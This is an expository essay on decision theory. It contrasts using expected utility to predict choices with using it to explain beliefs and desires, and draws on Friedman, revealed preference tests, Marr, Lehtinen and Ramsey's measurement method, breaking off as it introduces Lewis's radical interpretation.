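# Decision theory for predicting choices and for explaining beliefs and desires: when the mechanism can be left out

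## Decision theory as a model, and two uses of it

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose when they are unsure what will result. Its standard version, expected utility theory, models an agent as choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how much the agent wants each possible result, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. Economists and other social scientists use the model to predict what people will buy, insure or vote for. Some philosophers have wanted to use it to explain what beliefs and desires are. Both uses rely on the same equations but depend on different assumptions about psychology, so a finding that undermines one may not undermine the other.

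A small example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has all the parts of the model. A walker has to decide between two acts, taking an umbrella or leaving it behind. There are two states of the world that she can't control: rain and no rain. Suppose she puts the chance of rain at 0.6, and the numbers in the table measure how much she wants each outcome.

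| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 | 4 |

Taking the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker in the model takes it. In general, for an act A and a set of states s₁ to sₙ of which exactly one will turn out to be actual:

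EU(A) = P(s₁) · u(A, s₁) + P(s₂) · u(A, s₂) + … + P(sₙ) · u(A, sₙ)

P(s) is the agent's probability for a state, and u(A, s) is the utility of what happens if she does A in that state. Some versions, including Richard Jeffrey's, instead use the probability of the state *given the act*, which matters when the act makes a state more or less likely. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, so the two versions agree here.

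The formula also predicts what the walker will do on mornings nobody has observed. With these utilities, she should switch at a rain probability of 0.5, and at 0.4 she should leave the umbrella behind, by an expected utility of 6 to 5. The predictions depend on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the utilities were 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry with free hands, she would rank the outcomes in the same order, but at the original 0.6 chance of rain she should now leave the umbrella, by 4.4 to 4.

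### Preferences, axioms and what the theorems prove

The basic notion is preference, a comparison between two options. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives its two usual readings. To prefer A to B is either to judge A more worth choosing or to be disposed to choose A when both are available. Utility is a number for how strongly an agent prefers an outcome relative to others. Subjective probability is a number for how confident she is that some state is the actual one. All three are constructs, in the sense that their place in the theory defines them.

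The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses holidays to explain where the numbers come from, an idea that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two, and adjust the odds until she doesn't care which she gets. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if they are 1 and 5, it is 4. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

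Two people can have all the same preferences, including preferences between lotteries, even if one finds Cardiff wonderful and the other finds it merely the least bad option. You can't tell this difference in desire from their utilities.

The method works only if the agent's preferences hang together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944 what that takes. Modern statements of their result use four axioms:

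- Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does when each is the prize in a lottery with the same odds and the same alternative prize.

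Transitivity is the simplest example of why such conditions matter. If a person strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utilities can represent those preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

How much an axiom assumes about people depends on what one takes preferences to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about completeness. If preferences are just choices, completeness holds automatically, because a person who has to choose will choose something. If they are judgements, completeness is a strong assumption, because many people have no settled view on, for example, whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty.

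A representation theorem proves that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given. An agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy its four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, and any two such functions differ only in zero point and unit. In 1954 Leonard Savage derived the agent's probabilities as well as her utilities from a longer list of axioms on preferences among acts, and showed that the probabilities are unique. His theorem requires the agent to have preferences among a very large stock of acts, including an "act" that ends in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

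These theorems are about how choices can be described. They do not establish that anybody has utilities in her head, let alone that she multiplies them by probabilities before choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes a minimal claim, that agents behave *as if* they had such quantities and ranked acts by them, from a bolder one, that they behave this way because they actually have degrees of belief and desire which determine what they choose. The theorems support both claims equally, so anyone defending the bolder one needs support from elsewhere.

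### A model and its applications

Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, gives a general account of how this can happen. He applies an idea from the way some scientists work to the everyday habit of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. He takes a model to be a hypothetical structure, and usually a family of structures made from the same ingredients. For instance, "the" one-locus model of natural selection is a large class of imaginary populations, each with its own genotypes, fitness values and pattern of mating. A biologist can work out how one of these populations would evolve without claiming anything about a real one.

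Decision theory fits this description well. When we specify some acts, states, probabilities and utilities, we describe an imaginary chooser, like the walker with the umbrella. We can do this without claiming that any actual walker resembles her.

A model becomes a claim about its target when someone adds what Godfrey-Smith calls a construal, a view of how the model represents the target. One scientist may treat a model as an input-output device, using it to predict behaviour from circumstances without asking what happens in between. Another may treat the same model as a faithful map of the target's inner workings, and a third may think it has the basic architecture right but the details wrong. Ordinary people also move between construals. A driver who wonders whether the man in the next car wants to turn left only needs to know where the car will go, while a court that asks whether a defendant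 fired in fear of his life needs to know what went on inside him. Godfrey-Smith thinks all these construals are available and none is compulsory.

In his lecture notes *Dual Process Theory Opposes Decision Theory?*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill applies the same point to decision theory. He argues that because decision theory is a model, we can object to particular applications of it but not to the theory itself. That seems right, and it still leaves room for criticism, since an application is a claim about actual agents and can be false. If every application failed, the model would be of only mathematical interest. But we need further argument to conclude from the failure of one application that another fails too.

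Whoever applies the model must also decide what counts as a state and what counts as an outcome, because the model doesn't settle that either. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, uses the umbrella example again to show that a description that omits the weather can't include the probability of rain, though it can safely omit the probability of a dust storm on Mars. Thoma describes the worry that a modeller can remove any cycle of preferences by splitting one of its outcomes in two, so that "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" become different outcomes. If that were always allowed, no pattern of choice could count against the model, and its forecasts would be useless. Philip Pettit proposes separating two outcomes only where they differ in some quality the agent cares about. This rule is sensible, but it requires the modeller to know something about the agent's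 psychology beyond her preferences among outcomes before making any forecast.

The predictive use of decision theory is to forecast choices without making any claim about what goes on inside the agent. It treats expected utility theory as an as-if model, in which choices look as though a certain process produced them, whether or not it did. Milton Friedman's argument for judging such models by their predictions is the best-known defence of this use in economics. On this use, 0.6, 5 and 10 are settings that make the forecasts accurate, and the forecaster would replace them with any other numbers that forecast better.

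Jeffrey gave *The Logic of Decision* a different, philosophical aim, which *What Are Preferences?*, another of Butterfill's lecture notes, quotes as the "elucidation of the notions of subjective probability and subjective desirability or utility". The elucidatory use of the model is to say what beliefs and desires are and how they produce action. Butterfill wants this for a practical reason. Psychologists and philosophers constantly use the words "belief" and "desire", but everyday understanding of them probably varies with upbringing and culture, and some two thousand years of philosophy have not brought agreement. Researchers who use the words differently may think they disagree when they are talking about different things. Decision theory could give them a shared understanding of the terms, with subjective probability standing in for belief and preference for desire.

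Jeffrey's project is more ambitious than working out from the walker's behaviour how confident she is of rain, which is roughly what Thoma calls the interpretive use of decision theory. Jeffrey wants to say what her being 60 per cent confident consists in. The answer has to mention her other attitudes too, because her confidence in rain shows in her choices only in combination with some view about getting wet. Probability and utility therefore get their meaning together. It would matter a good deal to this project if the numbers turned out to be just values chosen for convenience.

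Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) observes that "utility" and "preference" have no single uncontroversial meaning, and that how to interpret them depends on what one wants decision theory for. Two people can therefore agree on every theorem and still mean different things by "preference".

The model is also used normatively, as a standard for how people ought to choose, and much of the philosophical literature is about this use. This report doesn't cover it further, because evidence that people fail to maximise expected utility doesn't settle whether they should.

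### Marr's cash register

A distinction David Marr drew in *Vision* (1982) also helps in deciding when the inner workings matter. He held that a machine that processes information has to be understood at three levels, which he explained using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The first level covers what the machine does and why. A register adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, paying for them in two piles should come to the same total as paying for them in one, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr points out that these conditions define addition. The second level, representation and algorithm, covers how the machine represents numbers and the steps it takes with them. Most registers use decimal digits, start from the right and carry. The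 third level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register without any wires or transistors.

An account of the first level is a computational description. Butterfill's *Dual Process Theory Opposes Decision Theory?* calls Marr's representations and algorithms "implementation details", a term that can easily cover the hardware too. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, and his own research supports this. He and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Evidence, mostly from experiments on perception, then persuaded them that the brain does not use it, so they replaced the algorithm and kept the computational theory unchanged.

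Expected utility resembles a description at Marr's top level. His shopping rules pick out addition much as the axioms pick out expected utility, and in neither case does it matter how the system gets its answer. But a computational description includes a claim about what a system is *for*, and the predictive use doesn't need one. A forecaster can predict a cash register's totals without any opinion about its purpose. Implementation details can also affect the system's answers. Marr notes that different algorithms fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. For example, a register that never carries adds 21 and 34 correctly but gets the wrong total for 27 and 35.

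Suppose psychologists find out how the walker comes to take her umbrella. She may weigh the forecast against the nuisance of carrying it. Or the umbrella may hang by the door, and because taking it has kept her dry before, seeing the door now prompts her to take it. For someone who only wants to predict her choices, the second finding is a problem only if it shows in those choices, for example if she takes the umbrella on a cloudless morning. For someone who wants the model to explain what her belief about rain and her wish to stay dry are, it could be a problem even on wet mornings, when the prediction is right, because the belief and the wish may have played no part in what she did. Or it could be an implementation detail that matters no more than how a register carries digits. Which psychological facts, then, could count against each use of the model?

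## Predicting choices as if people maximised

For prediction, the boldest answer is that facts about the walker's psychology count against the model only if they show in her choices. Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage gave this answer in 1948, while defending expected utility theory against an old objection. Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Economists had long assumed that each extra pound matters less to a person than the one before. If so, someone who maximised expected utility would never take even a fair bet, let alone buy a lottery ticket. Some therefore concluded that people don't maximise utility when they take risks. Friedman and Savage dropped the assumption about money instead.

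Suppose a man has £10,000, and his utilities are 0 for having nothing, 92 for £8,000, 97 for £9,000, 100 for £10,000 and 500 for £59,000. He faces a one in ten chance of losing everything, and an insurer charges £2,000 to cover it. Insurance leaves him with a certain £8,000, which has a utility of 92, while going without has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 = 90. He therefore insures, although the premium is twice his average loss. In a year without that risk, someone offers him a £1,000 lottery ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £50,000. Buying it has an expected utility of 0.99 × 97 + 0.01 × 500 = 101.03, against 100 for keeping his money, so he buys it, although the ticket returns only half its price on average. Both purchases maximise expected utility because his utility curve flattens as it approaches his present wealth and climbs more steeply above it.

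Friedman and Savage claimed only that, in a certain class of decisions, people behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities. They added that the hypothesis did not depend on whether people said they made these calculations, or on whether psychologists could find any sign that they did.

In 1953 Friedman extended the argument to economics as a whole. He began with the formula s = ½gt², which gives the distance a body falls in a vacuum. It also works very well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but it fails badly for a feather. The air pressure is about fifteen pounds per square inch in both cases, so we can't determine by measuring it whether it is near enough to zero for the formula to apply. We have to compare the predicted fall with the actual one.

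Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knew the formulas for the best directions of travel, judged every angle by eye and did the calculations almost instantly. He does none of this, and if we ask him how he does it, he may say he just figures it out. Friedman thought we could trust the predictions anyway, because a player who couldn't reach essentially the same results as the formulas wouldn't be an expert.

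This argument combines two separate claims. The first is that an economist should judge a hypothesis by its predictions, even if its assumptions are false as descriptions. The second is that selection makes behaviour approximate maximising. Friedman argued that firms that price and produce as a profit-maximiser would, whether through habit or by chance, prosper and grow, while the others lose money and eventually disappear. If he was right about selection, we have a reason to expect the predictions to succeed before we check them. If he was wrong, the first claim still stands, but we have to check each prediction before trusting it.

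The claim about selection is the weaker of the two. In *Three kinds of ‘as-if’ claims*, Lehtinen (2013) says it is commonly thought less than compelling, and quotes Gary Becker, who wrote in 1962 that counterexamples are easy to construct. Becker thought the argument showed only that a budget limits what irrational firms can do. The argument is weaker still for households, because a firm that persistently misprices its goods may go bankrupt, while a shopper with inconsistent tastes only buys worse groceries. Friedman put more weight on the many times the hypothesis had been applied without being contradicted, though he admitted that this evidence was scattered and very hard to document.

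Friedman also warned that a hypothesis that works for one purpose may not work for another, although its success should raise our confidence in it somewhat. Suppose that firms which want to collude adopt a particular system of delivered prices under certain market conditions. An economist can predict where the system will appear by assuming that the firms seek profit by any means, including monopoly. But a prosecutor who wants to know whether they *conspired* needs letters and memoranda. The same warning applies to anyone who moves from predicting the walker's behaviour to saying what her beliefs are.

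### From purchases to a utility function

Economists have a more exact way of checking whether choices look like maximising. It began in 1938, when Paul Samuelson tried to remove utility from the theory of demand, because most economists thought nobody could measure it. He wanted to derive the theory's restrictions on demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. He obtained some of them, and Hendrik Houthakker obtained the rest in 1950 by adding a further condition. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Beck (2024) observes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that a programme meant to eliminate utility ended up supplying tools for constructing it.

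The test needs only two goods and two shopping days. In the table, Ann and Beth each have 10 to spend on bread and cheese, and bread is listed first in each pair of numbers.

| Buyer | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost that day of her other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| Ann | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| Beth | (1, 2) | (8, 1) | 10 | 17 |
| Beth | (2, 1) | (1, 8) | 10 | 17 |

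On the first day Ann could have bought (4, 2) for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on more bread, for a total of (6, 2). She took (2, 4) instead. If she was maximising utility, and more food is better, then u(2, 4) is at least u(6, 2), which is greater than u(4, 2). On the second day she could have bought (2, 4) for 8 and added two pieces of cheese, but she took (4, 2). By the same reasoning, u(4, 2) is greater than u(2, 4). No utility function can satisfy both conditions. Without the assumption that more is better, a function that assigned the same number to every bundle would fit any purchases.

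Beth passes because she could not afford either day's bundle on the other day, so her purchases don't show which of the two she prefers. One function that fits her is u(x, y) = x^(2/3) + y^(2/3), where x is bread and y is cheese. On a budget of 10, it is highest at (8, 1) when prices are (1, 2) and at (1, 8) when prices are (2, 1). We can use it to predict that on a day we haven't seen, with the same budget and both goods priced at 1, she will buy five of each.

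Other functions fit Beth's purchases too. One takes the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y, so that her two bundles tie with others for best on the days she bought them. It also predicts five of each when both goods cost 1. But if cheese costs 3 and bread costs 1, the earlier function predicts that she will buy nine of bread and a third of a piece of cheese, while the new one predicts ten of bread and no cheese. Her past purchases can't settle which is right. According to a passage by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that Beck quotes, economists deal with this by choosing a family of utility functions in advance, estimating its parameters from the observed choices, and maximising the resulting function over the new options. The forecast therefore depends partly on the family they choose.

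With more purchases, the test must rule out longer contradictions as well as pairs like Ann's. If someone's purchases show that she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she mustn't buy C when A costs less. Economists call this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies it exactly when they all fit some utility function that assigns higher utility to having more.

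### How consistent real choices are

Almost everybody fails an all-or-nothing test if it goes on long enough, so Afriat also proposed a score. To calculate it, we multiply every budget by the same fraction and count a bundle as rejected only if the buyer could have afforded it with the smaller sum. The score is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. Ann's is 0.8, because with 8 to spend she could just afford the rejected bundle and would have nothing left over to improve it. This means she may be wasting as much as a fifth of her money through inconsistency.

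Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran this test in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each subject made 25 choices online. In each round the subject divided points between two accounts by clicking on a spot along a line on a graph. The slope of the line set how many points in one account the subject had to give up for a point in the other, and the computer drew a new line at random every round. At the end the computer picked one round and, with equal probability, one of its two accounts, and the subject received €0.25 for every point in that account.

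The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove a typical subject's contradictions. Older subjects scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger ones, and low-income subjects about 3 points lower than high-income ones. In an earlier laboratory version, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 over 50 rounds, although more rounds make the test harder. Among households with similar incomes, education and other characteristics, those in which the person managing the finances scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth.

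These results give the as-if model some support, but the score measures how well *some* utility function fits people's past choices, not how well that function would predict their next ones. The link with wealth suggests that consistent people make better financial decisions, which doesn't mean that economists can forecast those decisions.

People can also behave oddly and still get a perfect score. Someone who always puts every point in the same account is perfectly consistent, since she acts as if only that account mattered. But the accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever hers is the more expensive one, she could get more points at the same odds by using the other. Twenty-nine of the Dutch subjects chose roughly this way. When Choi and colleagues made the test stricter by requiring the two accounts to be interchangeable, the average score fell to 0.733.

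None of this tests expected utility in particular, which requires much more than consistency. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, did test it, with subjects in laboratories in California who divided their money among three equally likely accounts in 50 rounds. They scored each subject's choices against three standards:

| What must fit the subject's choices | Subjects scoring above 0.95 |
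|---|---|
| Some utility function | 63.1% |
| One that also never ranks a plainly worse gamble higher | 28.0% |
| An expected utility function | 16.1% |

Expected utility theory therefore came within 5 per cent of fitting about one subject in six. For 85.1 per cent of subjects, the shortfall from perfect consistency to the middle standard, which doesn't require the theory's distinctive axiom, independence, was larger than the further loss from requiring expected utility. Switching to one of the theory's well-known rivals wouldn't improve forecasts much for most of these people, because the rivals usually relax independence and keep the rest. Whether a 5 per cent tolerance is too strict or too generous depends on what the forecast is for.

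### The case for mindless economics

An economist can use these methods while believing that preferences are real states of mind which choices help us measure. Two economic theorists went much further. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, an essay that appeared in its final form in 2008, argued against the new field of neuroeconomics, which uses findings about the brain to test economic models. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims about economic science in the essay:

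- Only evidence about people's choices should test an economic theory.
- The content of a theory consists solely of what it implies about choices, so that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent.
- A theory should represent choice behaviour, ideally as the maximisation of some objective.

The reasoning behind the first claim is that a brain scan can't contradict a model that makes no assumption about the brain. To refute the model, a researcher has to change something in people's circumstances, such as a price, and show that they respond in a way the model rules out. Gul and Pesendorfer objected to using neuroscientific evidence to reject such a model. They had no objection to economists getting ideas from psychology, and in a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they call it common practice to use psychological insights as inspiration.

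Using decision theory to predict choices doesn't require any of the three claims at full strength, but it does require the part of the first which says that a scan with no bearing on choices is not evidence against an as-if model. If scans or questionnaires improved the forecasts, a forecaster should use them. *How mindless is standard economics really?*, a reply to the essay, goes further and argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because it has content that no choice procedure can reveal.

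The second claim is about what a theory means, which a forecaster doesn't need to settle. Two models that make the same prediction about every choice are equally useful to her, whether or not they are the same theory. Dietrich and List object to the claim by pointing to archaeology, where the evidence is pots and pans but the theories are about how people lived.

The third claim fits poorly with Friedman's standard of judging models by their predictions. If a few rules of thumb predicted people's choices better than any maximising model, anyone who applied that standard would have to prefer the rules.

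### One game, different mechanisms

Game theory extends decision theory to situations where each participant's result depends on what the others do. It provides the clearest cases of a single model working for very different mechanisms. For example, two firms might each choose between keeping prices high and cutting them. If both keep prices high, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one cuts, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0, and if both cut, each gets 1. Each firm does better by cutting whatever its rival does, so we should expect both to cut and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

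This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects deciding whether to confess. Countries deciding on environmental policy can face the same structure, as can male bowerbirds, which can guard their own bowers or raid a neighbour's. A firm may work out its decision with spreadsheets in a meeting, but no such process happens in a bowerbird.

Rock-paper-scissors is an even more extreme case. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males hold large territories and take mates from blue males. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep out yellow males, and yellow males slip unnoticed into the territories of orange males. When one colour becomes common, the colour that beats it does better. Similarly, a child who plays rock too often in the hand game will lose to anyone who notices. The child chooses each move, but a lizard inherits its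 colour, and differences in breeding success change how common each colour is from one generation to the next.

If the same model explains all these cases, and the processes behind them differ, then the model can't depend on any one process. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that the model fits every case. The payoffs are matings for a lizard, profits for a firm and the satisfaction of winning for a child, so whoever applies the game has to show in each case that the payoffs have the right pattern. Some process also has to push behaviour towards the higher payoffs. Selection does this for the lizards, and attention to the opponent may do it for the children. Where no process does, the game gives the wrong prediction, even if its payoffs describe the situation well.

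### What an as-if claim asserts

The claim that someone behaves as if she maximised utility can mean different things. Lehtinen sorts such claims by looking at what he calls the underlying attribution. In "A behaves as if it were B", the attribution is that A *is* B, and whoever makes the as-if claim doesn't assert that this is true. He distinguishes three kinds of claim and divides one of them in two.

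In one version of the divided kind, the speaker knows that the claim about behaviour is inaccurate but thinks the error doesn't matter. An economist may say that people behave as if they optimised, while believing that they don't, because the result she cares about would be much the same either way. In the other version, the speaker leaves out real influences because they are small, as when we say that a ball falls as if it were in a vacuum. Here the attribution is still relevant, because the claim is closer to the truth when the air is closer to a vacuum.

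Friedman's billiard player belongs to another kind. The speaker ascribes thoughts to the player that he doesn't have, in order to describe his shots accurately, so the description can be right whether or not he knows the formulas. Lehtinen puts a voting model of his own in this group. The model gives each voter a numerical signal about how others will vote, such as −0.298234, and uses it to calculate the probability that a given option will win. No real voter uses numbers like these, but he defends the model by arguing that voters do weigh an option's chances against how much they care about the result. For example, someone who likes the Right best but thinks it has little chance is more likely to switch to the Centre if she abhors the Left than if she barely minds it. So a claim of this kind can be partly based on real psychology, even when nobody performs the calculation it describes.

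The remaining kind involves no claim about the mind, and his example comes from the game theorist Ken Binmore. When Binmore says that Eve chooses as though she were maximising expected utility, he means that her choices meet the consistency conditions for describing them that way. He would say the same whether or not she was trying to maximise anything. Eve could weigh up her expected utilities carefully and still fail the conditions because of arithmetic mistakes, while a creature that never weighed anything could meet them. Binmore also thinks it is a fallacy to say that Eve picks an option *because* its utility is greater, since the number only records her preference.

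Of the kinds of claim Lehtinen distinguishes, Binmore's contains the least about what goes on inside the chooser and fits the predictive use most closely. The economist who knows that people don't optimise asserts even less about behaviour, so we can't use her claim to predict what any particular person will do. Binmore's claim implies something definite about Eve's choices, and evidence like that in Ann's case can show that it is false.

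To be useful for prediction, a model must be accurate over the range of cases for which someone intends to use it, and how accurate depends on the purpose. A supermarket predicting its total cheese sales can tolerate errors about individual customers that cancel out, but an insurer deciding what to offer one customer can't. The range matters just as much, as Beth's case shows. Two utility functions that fit everything she had bought, and gave the same predictions at equal prices, gave different predictions when the price of cheese rose to 3. Friedman thought that the important problem for any such formula was to specify the circumstances in which it works, and Daniel Hausman later replied that examining the mechanism can help with this. A forecaster who never leaves familiar circumstances may not need to examine it. If she wants to predict the effect of a new tax, she needs some reason to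 believe that whatever produced the old choices will keep producing choices that fit the same utility function.

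## Using the theory to say what beliefs and desires are

A forecaster can give the walker whatever probabilities and utilities make the forecasts accurate. But someone who wants to explain her beliefs and desires needs numbers that describe her, and single choices aren't enough to determine them. *What Are Preferences?* illustrates this with a choice between two doors. Suppose bananas are behind the red door, chocolate is behind the blue one, and a subject opens the red door. She prefers bananas if she knows what is behind each door, but chocolate if she has the doors mixed up. We could work out her preference if we knew her beliefs, or her beliefs if we knew her preference, but we can't work out either from her choice alone.

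The holiday example avoided this problem by assuming that the person believed the lottery gave her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. We then used that belief to work out how much she wanted to go to Bangkok. An account of what belief is can't take such beliefs for granted.

### Ramsey's method

Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, asked what it means to be, say, two-thirds certain of something. He thought that if the phrase had no meaning, neither would a theory of how confident people ought to be. The difference between a firm belief and a weak one seemed to him to lie in how far we would act on it. He argued against measuring a belief by how strong it feels, since people often have hardly any feeling about the things they are surest of, because they take them for granted.

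Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reconstructs the method Ramsey built on this idea. The method starts from a person's preferences among prospects of the form "this if such-and-such happens, that if it doesn't", with no odds given. Suppose she can win a laptop, a pair of headphones, a book or a pencil, and that she likes the laptop best and the pencil least. Let N be the condition that the next ball drawn from a bucket is red. She doesn't care about the ball's colour for its own sake, so a laptop is worth the same to her whatever the colour. Ramsey called such a condition ethically neutral, though the term has nothing to do with ethics.

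We now offer her two gambles. One pays the laptop if N and the pencil if not, and the other pays the pencil if N and the laptop if not. If she doesn't mind which she gets, she must think N exactly as likely as not. To see why, let p be her probability for N. Her indifference means that

p · u(laptop) + (1 − p) · u(pencil) = p · u(pencil) + (1 − p) · u(laptop)

which we can rearrange as

(2p − 1) · (u(laptop) − u(pencil)) = 0

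She prefers the laptop, so the second bracket isn't zero. The first one must therefore be zero, which means p is 1/2. We had to know that she prefers the laptop, but not by how much, and we didn't have to look in the bucket.

Once we know one of her probabilities, we can use it to measure her desires, and then use her desires to measure her other beliefs. We set her desire for the laptop at 1 and her desire for the pencil at 0.

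| She is indifferent between | and | Therefore |
|---|---|---|
| laptop if N, pencil if not | pencil if N, laptop if not | P(N) = 1/2 |
| headphones for certain | laptop if N, pencil if not | u(headphones) = 1/2 |
| book for certain | headphones if N, pencil if not | u(book) = 1/4 |
| book for certain | laptop if it rains, pencil if not | P(rain) = 1/4 |

The last line follows because the gamble on rain is worth P(rain) · 1 + (1 − P(rain)) · 0, which equals P(rain), and she values it exactly as much as the book. We can make the scale as fine as we like by repeatedly halving the intervals, and we can extend it upwards. If the laptop lies halfway between the pencil and some better prize, that prize has a utility of 2.

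The scale gives a meaning to comparisons of how much more she wants one thing than another. To compare the step from headphones to laptop with the step from book to headphones, we can ask whether she would give up the headphones for a gamble that gives her the laptop if N and the book if not. On the figures above she would, since the gamble is worth 5/8 and the headphones 1/2.

For any event E, and any two prizes X and Y that she doesn't value equally, the general rule is

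P(E) = (u(Z) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(Y))

where Z is a prize she finds exactly as good as "X if E, Y if not". Ramsey had to assume that the answer comes out the same whichever prizes we use, and this assumption can fail. If her probability for rain is 1/4, then "laptop if it rains, headphones if not" should be worth 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8 to her. Suppose she turns out to value it at 3/4. The rule then puts her probability for rain at (3/4 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1/2, although the gamble with the pencil put it at 1/4. No single degree of confidence would fit both answers.

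The weather must also not change how good the prizes are. A laptop is as good on a wet day as on a dry one, but if the best prize were a picnic, "a picnic if it rains" would offer her something worse than a picnic. Ramsey dealt with this by assuming that, for any level of value, there is some possible course of events with that value in which it rains. Bradley finds this inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework. He suggests assuming instead that, for any other possibility, there is some further circumstance that together with rain would be exactly as good. For example, a wet picnic might be as good as a dry one if an old friend turned up.

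N raises a similar difficulty, because she does care about the colour of the ball once a laptop depends on it. Bradley concludes that no condition is neutral with respect to every prospect, and that the method only needs one that is neutral with respect to ordinary outcomes. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, proposes a new representation theorem that avoids the notion of neutrality. I don't think any of these repairs to the method threatens the basic idea.

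A more serious worry is that every line of the table assumes that she values gambles by their expected utility. Ramsey knew that people don't always do this, and called the theory a useful approximation to the truth. Bradley defends him by saying that all measurement relies on some theory of what is being measured, and that Ramsey was trying to show how to measure beliefs *given* this theory, not to prove it. That is a fair defence of the method, but the measurements are still only as good as the approximation, which wasn't close for most of the people Dembo and colleagues tested.

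### Two constructs of one theory

Jeffrey gave Ramsey's theory its own chapter in *The Logic of Decision*. It suited his purpose because we can use it to derive a person's degrees of belief and desire from acts, outcomes, the axioms and her preferences among prospects, without first understanding what those degrees are. In particular, we don't have to treat utility as an amount of pleasure, or as any other quantity that psychologists might identify without the theory.

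On this view, the axioms implicitly define their terms, much as the axioms of arithmetic do. There may be nothing more to the number three than its relations to the other numbers. Likewise, her probability of 1/4 for rain is whatever combines with her desires for laptops, books and pencils to produce the preferences in the table. *What Are Preferences?* quotes the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who in 1974 described subjective values and probabilities as "interrelated constructs of decision theory".

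Davidson wanted to treat the meanings of words in the same way. Suppose we know that someone holds a sentence true. If we also know what she means by it, we can often tell what she believes, and if we know what she believes, we can work out what she means. When we know neither, we can't work out both from that fact alone, just as we can't work out both a belief and a desire from a single choice. In *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection of essays, Davidson (2004) builds on the decision theories of Ramsey and Jeffrey and adds a theory of meaning, so that an interpreter solves for belief, desire and meaning together.

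In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, Davidson says it would be too much to ask for a reduction of the three notions to something more behavioural, neurological or physiological, and he doubts that we could analyse one of them in terms of the other two. Elucidation is therefore a more modest aim than a dictionary definition. We learn what belief is by learning exactly how it fits with desire and choice, as we learn what a bishop is in chess by learning how it moves.

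According to the abstract of *Probability and Partial Belief*, however, Ramsey's 1929 postscript to his essay replaced his psychological reading of subjective probability with one on which it is a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. The equations were the same under both readings, so support for the psychological one has to come from something other than the mathematics.

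### Is the theory just common sense?

David Lewis thought that what everybody knows about people already provided the support. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges on his particles, and nothing else about him in particular. He asks how these facts make it true that Karl believes, wants and means what he does, not how an investigator could find out.

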